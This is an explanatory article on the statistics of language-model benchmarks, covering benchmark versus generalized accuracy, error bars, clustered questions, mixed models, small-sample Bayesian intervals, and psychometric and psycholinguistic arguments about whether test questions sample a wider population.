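# Whether benchmark questions are representative samples of language model capability

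## What a benchmark score is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run artificial intelligence (AI) models on the tasks and publish the results, usually as the percentage each model got right, so that others can compare models and follow progress. The practice is older than language models, which take in and produce text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) traces the modern form of benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Heads of technology companies now cite benchmark scores to shareholders, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent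 Systems.

GPQA-Diamond, one of the best-known benchmarks for language models, is a subset of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% of the GPQA questions right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, even with free use of the web and an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would yield 25%. The Diamond subset consists of the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. One of them gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, and the solver must pick which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. Each scored task like this is called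 a question, or an "item" in the literature on educational testing.

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page describes how a score is produced. The tester sends the model a question with four options and tells it to reason step by step and end with a set phrase naming one letter. A program finds that phrase in the reply and compares the letter with the answer key. GPT 5 Mini scored 80.30%, equivalent to 159 of 198 questions. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, the research organisation Epoch AI runs most models 16 times and averages the results. It gives no credit for replies in the wrong format, so one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

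A score of 80%, once remarkable, is now ordinary. GPT 5 Mini ranks 68th of the 138 models that Vals AI lists, and GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranking with 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning the best models score too near the top for the test to separate them. The 80% score is still a useful example because people use it to make three different claims.

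### Three readings of 80%

The most modest claim concerns the 198 questions and no others. NIST's *New Report* (2026), an announcement from the US standards agency, gives the name benchmark accuracy to a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that the model answers question *i* correctly on any one attempt, then for *n* questions

$$\text{benchmark accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i .$$

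The only uncertainty here comes from variation in the model's answers between runs, and a tester can make it as small as they like by repeating the run. The score also depends on the prompt and other settings. For the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, the developer reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in set-up.

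Few people care about those 198 questions for their own sake. They want to know how the model would do on questions of the same sort that nobody happened to include. NIST's term for this is generalized accuracy, the share that the model would answer correctly across the whole population of questions like those in the benchmark. In symbols, it is the average of *p*(*Q*) when *Q* is a question picked at random from that population:

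$$\text{generalized accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,[\,p(Q)\,].$$

The best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same 80%, but the uncertainty differs. When NIST analysed GPQA-Diamond results, the margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy because they also included the uncertainty from selecting the questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If one model beats another on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, a buyer may have no good reason to expect the same result on a different 198.

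The most ambitious claim is that the model has a capability, such as scientific reasoning or expertise in chemistry. When OpenAI presented its o1 model in 2024, it described GPQA-Diamond as a test of expertise and reported that o1 had outscored PhD-level experts the company had recruited to answer the same questions. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* added that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve. The claim about expertise is much broader than the claim about some problems, but both rest on the same percentage.

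Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* makes the same distinction with the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. Reading that result as strong reasoning ability means assuming it also holds for differently worded questions, other task formats and the conditions in which people will use the model. More questions and tighter margins of error improve only the estimate of performance on questions of the same kind. The chapter also describes a hypothetical coding benchmark built from a popular tutorial site, on which the top models are those whose training data included the site. Its scores could be perfectly stable from run to run and still reflect memorised solutions. The problem of validity is whether evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score, and it remains even after a tester has measured generalized accuracy precisely.

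### Populations, draws and margins of error

Inferring generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy is a sampling problem. In statistics, a population is everything a claim covers, in this case all the questions that might have gone into the benchmark. A random draw is a question selected from the population by chance. Draws are independent when knowing which question came up in one gives no information about the others. Ten questions about a single passage are not ten independent draws, because whoever picked the passage brought in all ten together.

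Suppose a model would answer exactly 80% of a population of 100,000 science questions correctly, and we draw 198 of those questions at random. The model might score 77% on one such batch and 82% on another. The standard error is the typical distance between a batch's score and the true 80%. For 198 independent draws, with one attempt at each question, it is about 2.8 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of questions halves it.

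A real tester has only one batch of questions and must estimate the true figure from the score on that batch. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a single batch, using a method whose range would contain the true figure for about 95 batches in every 100. For a score of 80% on 198 questions, the interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%.

This calculation depends on the questions having been chosen by lottery. If an editor had first removed every question that some earlier model could answer, the remaining questions would be harder than the population, and the score would probably fall. The tester could still compute a standard error, and it would be about the same as before. Adding more questions from the edited pool would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the score.

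### The holdout method

In classical machine learning, researchers could select test examples at random. To build a program that read handwritten digits, a researcher would collect images labeled with the correct digits and randomly split them into a training set and a test set. The program learned from the training set, and the researcher then tested it on the test set, which had been held out of training. Statisticians call this the holdout method.

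Freiesleben and Zezulka set out its logic in terms of errors. For a model *f* and a test set *D* of inputs *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ, the empirical error is the average penalty on the test set, and the expected error is the average penalty over the whole distribution from which the test data came:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D} \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell\big(f(X),Y\big)\big].$$

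A distribution is a population together with the chance of drawing each of its members. With right-or-wrong marking, the penalty ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so accuracy is one minus the error. The researcher observes the empirical error and wants to use it to estimate the expected error. Three conditions are together enough to justify this.

The test data must be independent of the model. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label. It makes no errors on those images but can only guess at new ones. A milder breach occurs when a researcher uses one model's test results to design the next, because the new model then depends on the test data. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that such reuse does not always make the estimate unreliable, although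 the margin of error that theory can guarantee may become much wider.

The test examples must also be independent draws from one distribution. A random split largely ensures this because chance alone determines which of the collected images end up in the test.

Finally, there must be enough test examples. According to the textbook, it takes about 2,500 to bring the standard error down to one percentage point in the worst case, where the model is right half the time, and 10,000 to be 95% confident that the score is within one point of the true accuracy. Many popular machine learning benchmarks have test sets of about 10,000 examples, some fifty times as many as GPQA-Diamond.

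The split also determines which population the score describes. This is easy to overlook because the formulas assume it. The researcher does not have to define "images of handwritten digits" or argue that the dataset represents all handwriting. The score applies to new images from the same source as the training images, and anyone can inspect the training set to see what that source was like. The guarantee does not extend to images from other sources. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay reports that image recognition accuracy did not carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, though the ranking of models did to a surprising degree.

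### Models that did not train for the test

Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, and testers then try the models on tasks for which nobody specifically prepared them. In few-shot evaluation, the tester does no training on the task but puts a handful of worked examples in the prompt before the question to be scored. The few-shot prompt for GPQA that Vals AI reproduces has five examples, including questions about a recessive gene, a titration, and a joke about two chemists leaving the laboratory. In zero-shot evaluation, the prompt contains instructions but no examples.

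Five examples can show a model what form an answer should take, but they are far too few to define a population, so they cannot serve as a training set in the holdout method. All 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond are test questions, and they were not randomly split from a larger set.

The mathematics still holds without a random split. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model can be evaluated on a problem it was not trained for. Any finished model has some expected error on any distribution of questions, and random draws from that distribution would estimate it. But the random split used to supply both a distribution for the score to describe and a reason to believe that the test questions were drawn from it. Without the split, both have to come from somewhere else.

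Many older benchmarks have a training set, which testers now leave unused. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) observes that researchers built many benchmarks for models that would first be trained further on a known set of examples with a fixed list of labels. People now run the same benchmarks on general-purpose models. The test questions may still be a fair sample of the collection they were drawn from, but a general-purpose model has no closer connection to that collection than to any other. Its score matters only if there is some independent reason to care about the questions in that collection.

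Independence between model and test is also harder to establish. The Max Planck essay notes that evaluators neither know nor control what a language model has read, and that a weaker model can score higher than a stronger one if only the weaker one met similar material in training. The worst case is contamination, the presence of the test questions themselves in the training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) treats such leakage as the most important pitfall in the field and recommends competitions as a steady source of new tasks. The Max Planck essay proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. This makes comparisons fairer and restores something like the old training set, but it measures what a model can do after preparation, and most users will use the model without that preparation.

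Error bars on few-shot scores depend on an assumption about where the questions came from. Biderman and colleagues developed lm-eval, a widely used program for running benchmarks that reports a standard error by default. It calculates this error with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the scored questions and measures how much the average varies. Biderman and colleagues note that this requires assuming the questions are "samples from some distribution of interesting questions in the world". They distinguish the standard error from the variation between repeated runs of the model on the same questions. The program does the same calculation whether the questions were randomly sampled or hand-picked.

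Without a random split, the case for treating a benchmark's questions as representative depends on how its makers collected them. For GPQA-Diamond, experts wrote questions intended to be hard to answer with a web search, other people attempted them, and the makers kept those that experts got right and non-experts mostly got wrong. The 198 remaining questions may well resemble others that the same writers would have produced and the same checkers would have let through. Treating them as a sample of graduate-level science, or of what working chemists ask a chatbot, requires evidence about how the writers chose their topics and what the filter removed.

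## Error bars when questions are treated as random draws

Statisticians can calculate how uncertain a benchmark score would be if its questions were random draws, without first settling whether they were. Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, does this for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He assumes that a benchmark's questions came at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population and applies formulas that social scientists have used for decades. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), argues that researchers should want to know the average score over that population, not the observed score.

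Most benchmark papers include no such calculation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

### From question scores to a standard error

Miller splits the score on question *i* into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

The question mean *x*ᵢ is the average score the model would get on that question over endless attempts. If answers are marked right or wrong, it equals the chance *p*ᵢ of a correct answer. The noise term *ε*ᵢ is the score on one attempt minus that average. If a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right, then *x*ᵢ is 0.7, and the noise is +0.3 when the model succeeds and −0.7 when it fails. Over many attempts, the noise averages out to zero.

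The mean of *x* over the whole population is generalized accuracy, and the best estimate of it is the average score on the *n* questions in the benchmark, written *s̄*. According to the central limit theorem, averages of many independent draws follow a bell curve around the true mean. The standard deviation of that curve is the standard error, which a tester can estimate from how widely the scores on individual questions vary:

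$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar{s})^2}\,.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. When the model makes one attempt at each question and every answer is right or wrong, the standard error formula reduces almost exactly to √(*s̄*(1 − *s̄*)/*n*). This gives the 2.8-point standard error for a score of 80% on 198 questions.

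### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

A score can be off because the draw happened to bring in easy or hard questions, or because the model happened to answer well or badly on the day. If the model attempts each question *K* times and the tester averages the results, the two kinds of luck add up as follows:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right).$$

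Var(*x*), the variance between questions, measures how much the question means differ. E[*σ*²], the variance within questions, measures how much the model's scores vary when it answers the same question repeatedly, averaged over questions. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression.

Suppose a model attempts each of a benchmark's 200 questions ten times, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of these probabilities is 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution on [0, 1]. A single attempt at a question with success probability *x* has variance *x*(1 − *x*), which averages 1/6 across the questions.

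For benchmark accuracy the 200 questions are fixed, so the variance between them plays no part:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{1/6}{10 \times 200}} \approx 0.009 .$$

For generalized accuracy both terms count:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{1/12 + (1/6)/10}{200}} \approx 0.022 .$$

The standard error is therefore 0.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 for generalized accuracy. If the model scored 50%, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 52% for these 200 questions, but from about 46% to 54% for the population. Changing the number of attempts affects the two standard errors very differently:

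| Attempts per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy (points) | Standard error, generalized accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.0 |

Repeated attempts eventually measure the model's accuracy on these 200 questions precisely, but they provide no information about any others. Similarly, a pollster who interviews the same 200 voters a hundred times learns nothing about other voters from the repeat interviews. Reducing the error in generalized accuracy below two points requires more questions.

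An easy mistake is to treat the example's 2,000 answers as separate draws, which would give a standard error of 1.1 points, half the correct figure. Miller warns against this because ten answers to one question are not ten independent draws from the population. Averaging the attempts at each question first, then putting the 200 averages into the formula, gives the correct standard error.

*Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) derived the same split and measured it by having four open models answer every question in four benchmarks 50 times. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, the smaller Llama 3.1 model's score had a standard error of 1.87 points with one deterministic answer per prompt. Averaging 50 sampled answers per prompt reduced this only to 1.51. By the paper's formula, inconsistent answers then contributed less than 0.2 points,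 and almost all the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of prompts. Single runs were much less reliable, with the best and worst of the 50 scoring 8.3 points apart.

Some testers try to reduce the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Miller advises against this, using the example of a true-or-false test where the model's average scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives the answer it previously favoured, so each question's average becomes 0 or 1. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts at the same questions can't reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar tradeoff when comparing real models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Inconsistent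 answers were the larger source of error at a temperature of 0.8 and question selection was the larger source at 0.2, while the total error stayed about the same.

For tests in which the model answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning, a better way to remove the noise is to score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Language models produce text in small units called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token, so if the correct option is B, the score is the probability of the token "B". In the uniform example, this reduces the variance by two thirds compared with marking one answer per question, which is as much as unlimited repetition could achieve.

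Sometimes benchmark accuracy is all that anyone needs. Wang's examples are famous unsolved problems, which matter for their own sake, and a driving theory test whose full list of questions is public. For most other tests, Wang argues that the error bar should account for question selection. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals for Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because they account only for variation between runs.

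### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far require questions to be drawn independently. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for real benchmarks, because several questions can come from the same subject or source. For instance, a model that misunderstands a passage in a reading test may get every question about it wrong.

Miller deals with this by using clustered standard errors, in which a cluster is a group of questions that entered the benchmark together. If *r*ᵢ,c is the score on question *i* in cluster *c* minus the average score *s̄*, the formula can be written as

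$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i<j} r_{i,c}\,r_{j,c}}\,.$$

The added term multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average for every pair of questions in the same cluster, then sums the products. A pair increases the term when both scores are above average or both are below, and decreases it when they fall on opposite sides. If scores within clusters are unrelated, these products roughly cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error, but if scores within each cluster always agree, the cluster provides only as much information as one question.

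Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
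| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would have. Correcting for clustering changed the error bars for RACE-H only slightly, so the number of questions per passage is not enough to predict how much clustering affects them. The effect also depends on how strongly success on one question is correlated with success on others about the same passage.

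The clustered formula itself needs many clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded a model's score on each. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary confidence intervals were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the score for the whole pool only 51% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

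Resampling entire templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, raised this figure to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the same approach succeeded only 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories. With a single repository it never worked, because one cluster contains no evidence about how much clusters differ. Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation within clusters from other data, such as earlier models' results. If each cluster has *V* questions and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the tester multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by

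$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}\,.$$

With ten variants per template and the measured correlation of 0.74, this makes the interval 2.8 times as wide. The wider interval contained the pool score 93% of the time.

### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, some of the luck cancels out. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, but it may hardly affect the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. For models *A* and *B*,

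$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of leading models on popular benchmarks. If the correlation is 0.5 and both models' question scores have the same variance, pairing halves the variance of the difference and reduces its standard error by about 30%.

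Averaging several attempts helps even more in paired comparisons, because pairing has already removed much of the variance between questions. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half the problems, two scores compared without pairing must differ by 11 points to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

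The same reasoning can be used to decide how long a benchmark should be. Miller calculates that a tester would need 969 questions to detect a true difference of three points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The example assumes evenly spread scores, a correlation of 0.5 and no noise in the answers. Miller uses a paired variance of 1/9, but these assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. GPQA-Diamond has far fewer questions than either figure requires.

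### NIST's statistical model

In February 2026 NIST published its own framework, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, report AI 800-3), which separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. The report compares several ways of estimating each, using answers from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of general knowledge).

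The simplest way to estimate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. NIST finds this method valid for generalized accuracy, though running more attempts per question gives tighter intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the method makes the intervals too wide because it includes variation from sampling questions, even though the questions are treated as fixed. A tester who chooses a formula before deciding which accuracy to report can end up with intervals that are too wide or too narrow.

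Keller and colleagues also use a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a type of regression that is common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. A GLMM describes all the models' answers to all the questions at once. In a basic version for right-or-wrong answers, the chance *p*ₘᵢ that model *m* answers question *i* correctly satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\tau^2).$$

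The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which is 0 for a 50% chance and 2 for an 88% chance. The number *θ*ₘ is a fixed effect, so the analyst estimates it separately for each model. The difficulty *b*ᵢ is a random effect, so the analyst treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates its standard deviation *τ* from the data. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human tests, uses closely related equations. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) applies a GLMM to language models' yes-or-no answers about 200 papers, with a random effect for each paper because several questions concern each one.

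To get generalized accuracy from the equation, the analyst averages the chance of success over the whole curve of difficulties:

$$\text{generalized accuracy of } m = \mathbb{E}_{b}\!\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b)}}\right].$$

The order of these steps matters. A model with *θ* = 2 has an 88% chance on a question of average difficulty. But if *τ* is also 2, its average chance over all questions is only about 78%, because hard questions lower its chance more than easy ones raise it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) simulates this step by drawing many random effects and averaging the resulting probabilities.

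On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those of the simpler methods, with narrower confidence intervals. The added precision depends on assumptions that the simpler methods don't make. In the basic version above, question difficulties must follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale, and a question must be hard or easy to the same degree for every model. Contamination would violate the second assumption, because a model that had seen a question in training would be much more likely to answer it correctly than its general ability would predict. NIST acknowledges the extra assumptions and says that GLMMs also give analysts some ways to check them against the data.

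A GLMM can also show where the variance comes from. NIST gives the example of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, including a table of penguins, and the other requires judging whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently across repeated attempts, but their success varied more between questions. A tester adding runs would therefore gain more from repeated attempts on the logic task and from new questions on the table task.

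Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had used a similar approach a year earlier. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers software for multilevel models that represent the nested structure of test data, such as attempts within questions and questions within subject areas. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with simpler methods, and reports that those ignoring the structure gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between AI models. The multilevel models were also more stable than a bootstrap over clusters when data were scarce. Arawjo, however, considers GLMMs hard to fit to small samples, which are common in AI testing.

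### When the benchmark is small

The central limit theorem promises a bell curve only for large samples, and many demanding benchmarks are short. One round of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that testers often use, has 15 problems, and MLE-Bench has 75 machine learning competitions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, investigated how well the usual intervals perform at such sizes. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.)

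One study checked confidence intervals on simulated tests, where the true accuracy is known. It drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of right-or-wrong results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. It then calculated confidence intervals for all 80,000 sets and counted how many contained the true accuracy. The usual 95% intervals did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

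The problem is that the interval's width is calculated from the observed score. If a model scores unusually close to 0% or 100% by chance, its score is misleading, yet its interval is unusually short. A model that answers every question on a 20-question test correctly gets an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals like this, and others that extended above 100%, in published results from a 20-question test of tool use.

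They recommend a Bayesian calculation instead. It begins with a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the results. Theirs is uniform and makes every accuracy between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *S* correct answers to *N* questions, the updated distribution for the accuracy *θ* is

$$\theta \mid \text{data} \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+N-S).$$

The beta distribution describes quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Its middle 95% is the credible interval, which contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, given the prior and the statistical model. For 20 correct answers out of 20, this interval runs from 84% to 99.9%. The Wilson score interval, an older non-Bayesian formula that Bowyer and colleagues also recommend for single scores, gives 84% to 100%. The choice makes little difference for GPT 5 Mini's 159 correct answers on GPQA-Diamond, where the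 usual interval is 75% to 86% and both alternatives give 74% to 85%.

For grouped questions they add another layer. The model has an overall accuracy *θ* and a separate accuracy *θ*ₜ for each group *t*, such as a reading passage:

$$\theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big), \qquad y_{i,t}\sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\theta_t).$$

Here *y*ᵢ,ₜ is 1 if the answer to question *i* in group *t* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The larger *d* is, the less the groups vary in difficulty. The analyst gives *θ* and *d* priors and estimates them together. In the simulations, this method's intervals contained the true accuracy at the intended rate for every sample size, while intervals based on ordinary or clustered standard errors contained it too rarely on small tests.

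These results somewhat favor the Bayesian methods, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data with the same distributions that their calculations assumed. Under those conditions, Bayesian intervals are guaranteed to perform correctly on average. When they ran simulations with true accuracies drawn from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals became less reliable but generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

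Arawjo later tested a wider range of methods on simulated data and on small subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were again too narrow on tests with fewer than 100 questions. But for paired comparisons with right-or-wrong answers, Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method got worse above about 125 questions. An adjusted version of the standard formula, by the statisticians Bonett and Price, did better in the worst cases and ran much faster. Everyone in this debate accepts the ordinary formulas for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions, but they disagree about what to use for smaller benchmarks, which include many of the hardest tests.

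### The assumption behind the error bars

A standard error describes how much a score would vary if the questions were drawn again, so its size depends on how they would be drawn. Qiu demonstrated this on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. In one design, each draw took all the problems from 12 of the combinations, so the mix of subjects and levels changed between draws. Ordinary 95% intervals then contained the target score only 58% of the time. In another design, with the same problems and language model, the mix stayed fixed and the same kind of interval contained the target score 99% of the time. Most finished benchmarks involved no draw at all, so the analyst has to decide which hypothetical draw the error bar should describe.

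The more elaborate methods also assume that the questions were drawn at random. Clustered standard errors account for known connections between questions, such as a shared passage, but not for unrecorded ones, such as one writer's favourite topics. A GLMM can reveal a strange question or a poor fit to the bell curve. NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, for instance, found that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. But all such checks use only the questions in the benchmark, and the missing ones could differ in ways that can't be detected from the data.

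Even Anthropic, which argues for error bars, claims only that conclusions should generally hold on a new test whose questions have "the same difficulty distribution as the original eval". If the new questions are harder, or hard in different ways, the standard error does not indicate how far the score will move.

Qiu measured such a shift on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks are divided very unevenly among 12 repositories. Qiu drew repositories with equal probability and then drew tasks within them, which overrepresented tasks from small repositories. The average score was 3 to 4 points below the score on all 500 tasks. This gap was separate from the random variation between draws, so repeating the draw would not have removed it. Qiu could measure it because results for all 500 tasks were available, but a benchmark maker has no results for questions that nobody wrote.

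## Whether a population of possible questions exists

Miller's error bars estimate how much a score would vary across sets of questions drawn from a hypothetical population. Decades before anyone tested a language model, psychologists were arguing about whether such populations exist, because the makers of school and intelligence tests also wanted to generalize from a few dozen questions to others they had not asked.

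### The universe of generalization

Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to work out how well one test score represents the scores that other versions of the test would have given. *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance* (Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam, 1965) gives the example of a psychologist who interprets a child's result on the Stanford-Binet intelligence test the same way whether the child took Form L or Form M, on a Tuesday or a Friday. The psychologist is therefore treating the result as one of many that would have served equally well. The paper calls this collection of acceptable observations a universe, and a person's average over it the universe score. Generalized accuracy is a universe score in which only the questions vary.

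Investigators choose the universe based on the conclusion they want to draw. Someone studying how a person's weight changes from hour to hour would generalize over weighing machines and nurses, but not over times of day. If they will use the same machine throughout, they might generalize only over nurses and times. Gleser and colleagues call the chosen set of conditions the universe of generalization. The choice also depends on who is taking the test. Brennan points out in the teaching module *Generalizability Theory* that an investigator can hardly say which essay prompts are admissible without some idea of who will write the essays.

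The main argument for a universe of possible questions is that anyone who uses a test score already assumes one exists. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes Cronbach and colleagues, who wrote in 1972 that a decision maker is "almost never interested" in the response to the particular questions on a test. The score would be just as acceptable if some of the questions were swapped for others. *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (McDonald, 2003) adds that the alternative is a "vicious particularism", in which adding or removing a single question changes what the test measures, so a short and a long version of the same test could never measure the same thing.

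This argument establishes what people mean by a score, but for the formulas, Gleser and colleagues also assume that the investigator drew the conditions of measurement, such as questions or raters, randomly and independently from the universe. They defend this as a much weaker assumption than those of earlier theorists, who required scores under different conditions to have equal variances and equal correlations. But a question can be acceptable even if nobody drew it at random.

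### Words as a sample of language

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, ran into the same problem with words. Suppose an experimenter times 50 people as they recognise 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the people are faster on the nouns. If the experimenter treats the people as a sample and the words as fixed, the analysis can show that other people would probably be faster on these 20 nouns too. But the experimenter wants to write about nouns in general. If the 20 nouns happened to be easy, testing another thousand people would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

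In 1973 Herbert Clark named this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. According to Schuurman (2011), his premise was that the words in an experiment are a sample of all the words the experimenter could have used. Using the error bar from repeated runs of a model to generalize to other questions is the same mistake.

Clark's remedy was a test that allows for both sources of variation. Experimenters commonly calculate an *F* ratio, which compares the difference between two conditions with the variation that chance would produce. *F*₁ treats only the people as a sample, and *F*₂ only the words. A cautious way to combine them is

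$$\min F' = \frac{F_1F_2}{F_1+F_2}.$$

If both ratios are 6 and the threshold for statistical significance is about 4, the difference passes each test separately, but min *F*′ is only 3. For a time, the *Journal of Memory and Language* made reporting min *F*′ a standard for publication.

Simulations supported the criticism of the usual tests more strongly than the proposed replacement. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases *F*₁ and *F*₂ produced false alarms at ten or more times the intended rate. But when the words differed little from one another, the combined tests were very conservative, so they would miss many real differences.

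In reply, *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers, 1999) argues that experimenters can control variation between words through the design of the experiment, and do not need separate analyses by people and by words. For example, in a counterbalanced test of whether a hint speeds up recognition, the experimenter shows each word with the hint to half the people and without it to the other half, so a hard word slows both conditions equally. Giving two models the same questions has a similar effect on a comparison between them.

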